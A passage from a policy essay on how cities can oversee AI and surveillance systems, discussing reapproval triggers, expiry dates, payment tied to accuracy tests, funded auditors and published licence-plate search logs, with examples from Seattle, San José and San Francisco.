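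The main weakness of requiring approval after an update, as Seattle's experience shows, is that the department making the change has to recognise it as major and volunteer for another vote. Seattle's transport department did neither when it added AI to its traffic cameras. A contract could require the supplier to notify the city's privacy office or auditor of changes, as well as the department. *The urban right to AI* goes further, proposing contract clauses that would require cities to reapprove a system after certain triggers and others that would end its use on a set date. The thesis includes experiments with Montréal residents, but these are about how people judge street images and don't test the clauses. A clear advantage of an expiry date is that the department loses the system if it does nothing, whereas inaction let San Francisco police keep using 22 technologies for years under the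 city's ordinance.

Good evidence from Acea supports tying payment to monitoring, which suits a buyer that cannot easily drop its supplier. A city buying AI might hold back a tenth of each month's fee until the supplier passes an accuracy test the city has written. The supplier might then tune its product to the test, so the city would need to change the questions regularly and have staff who could write them.

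Several other fixes therefore depend on a funded checker. Funded checking also has the longest record, in San José's reports and in Seattle's yearly reviews, which found breaches that residents had not reported. Seattle's auditors are more independent of the departments they check than San José's Privacy Office is. Governments could instead pay for outside certification, but the Defense Department's shortage of assessors shows that funding doesn't immediately produce people to do the work. A small city could share a checker with its neighbours, particularly if they all use the same supplier.

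Published logs would let people outside government do part of the checking. Police have a fair reason to withhold some details, because a plate number beside the reason for a search could identify a suspect or victim. San José removed the plates and the reasons from its 2025 log, but campaigners could still count how many searches lacked a case number. A city could publish that much every month, along with the name of the searching agency and the type of offence, without waiting for a records request.
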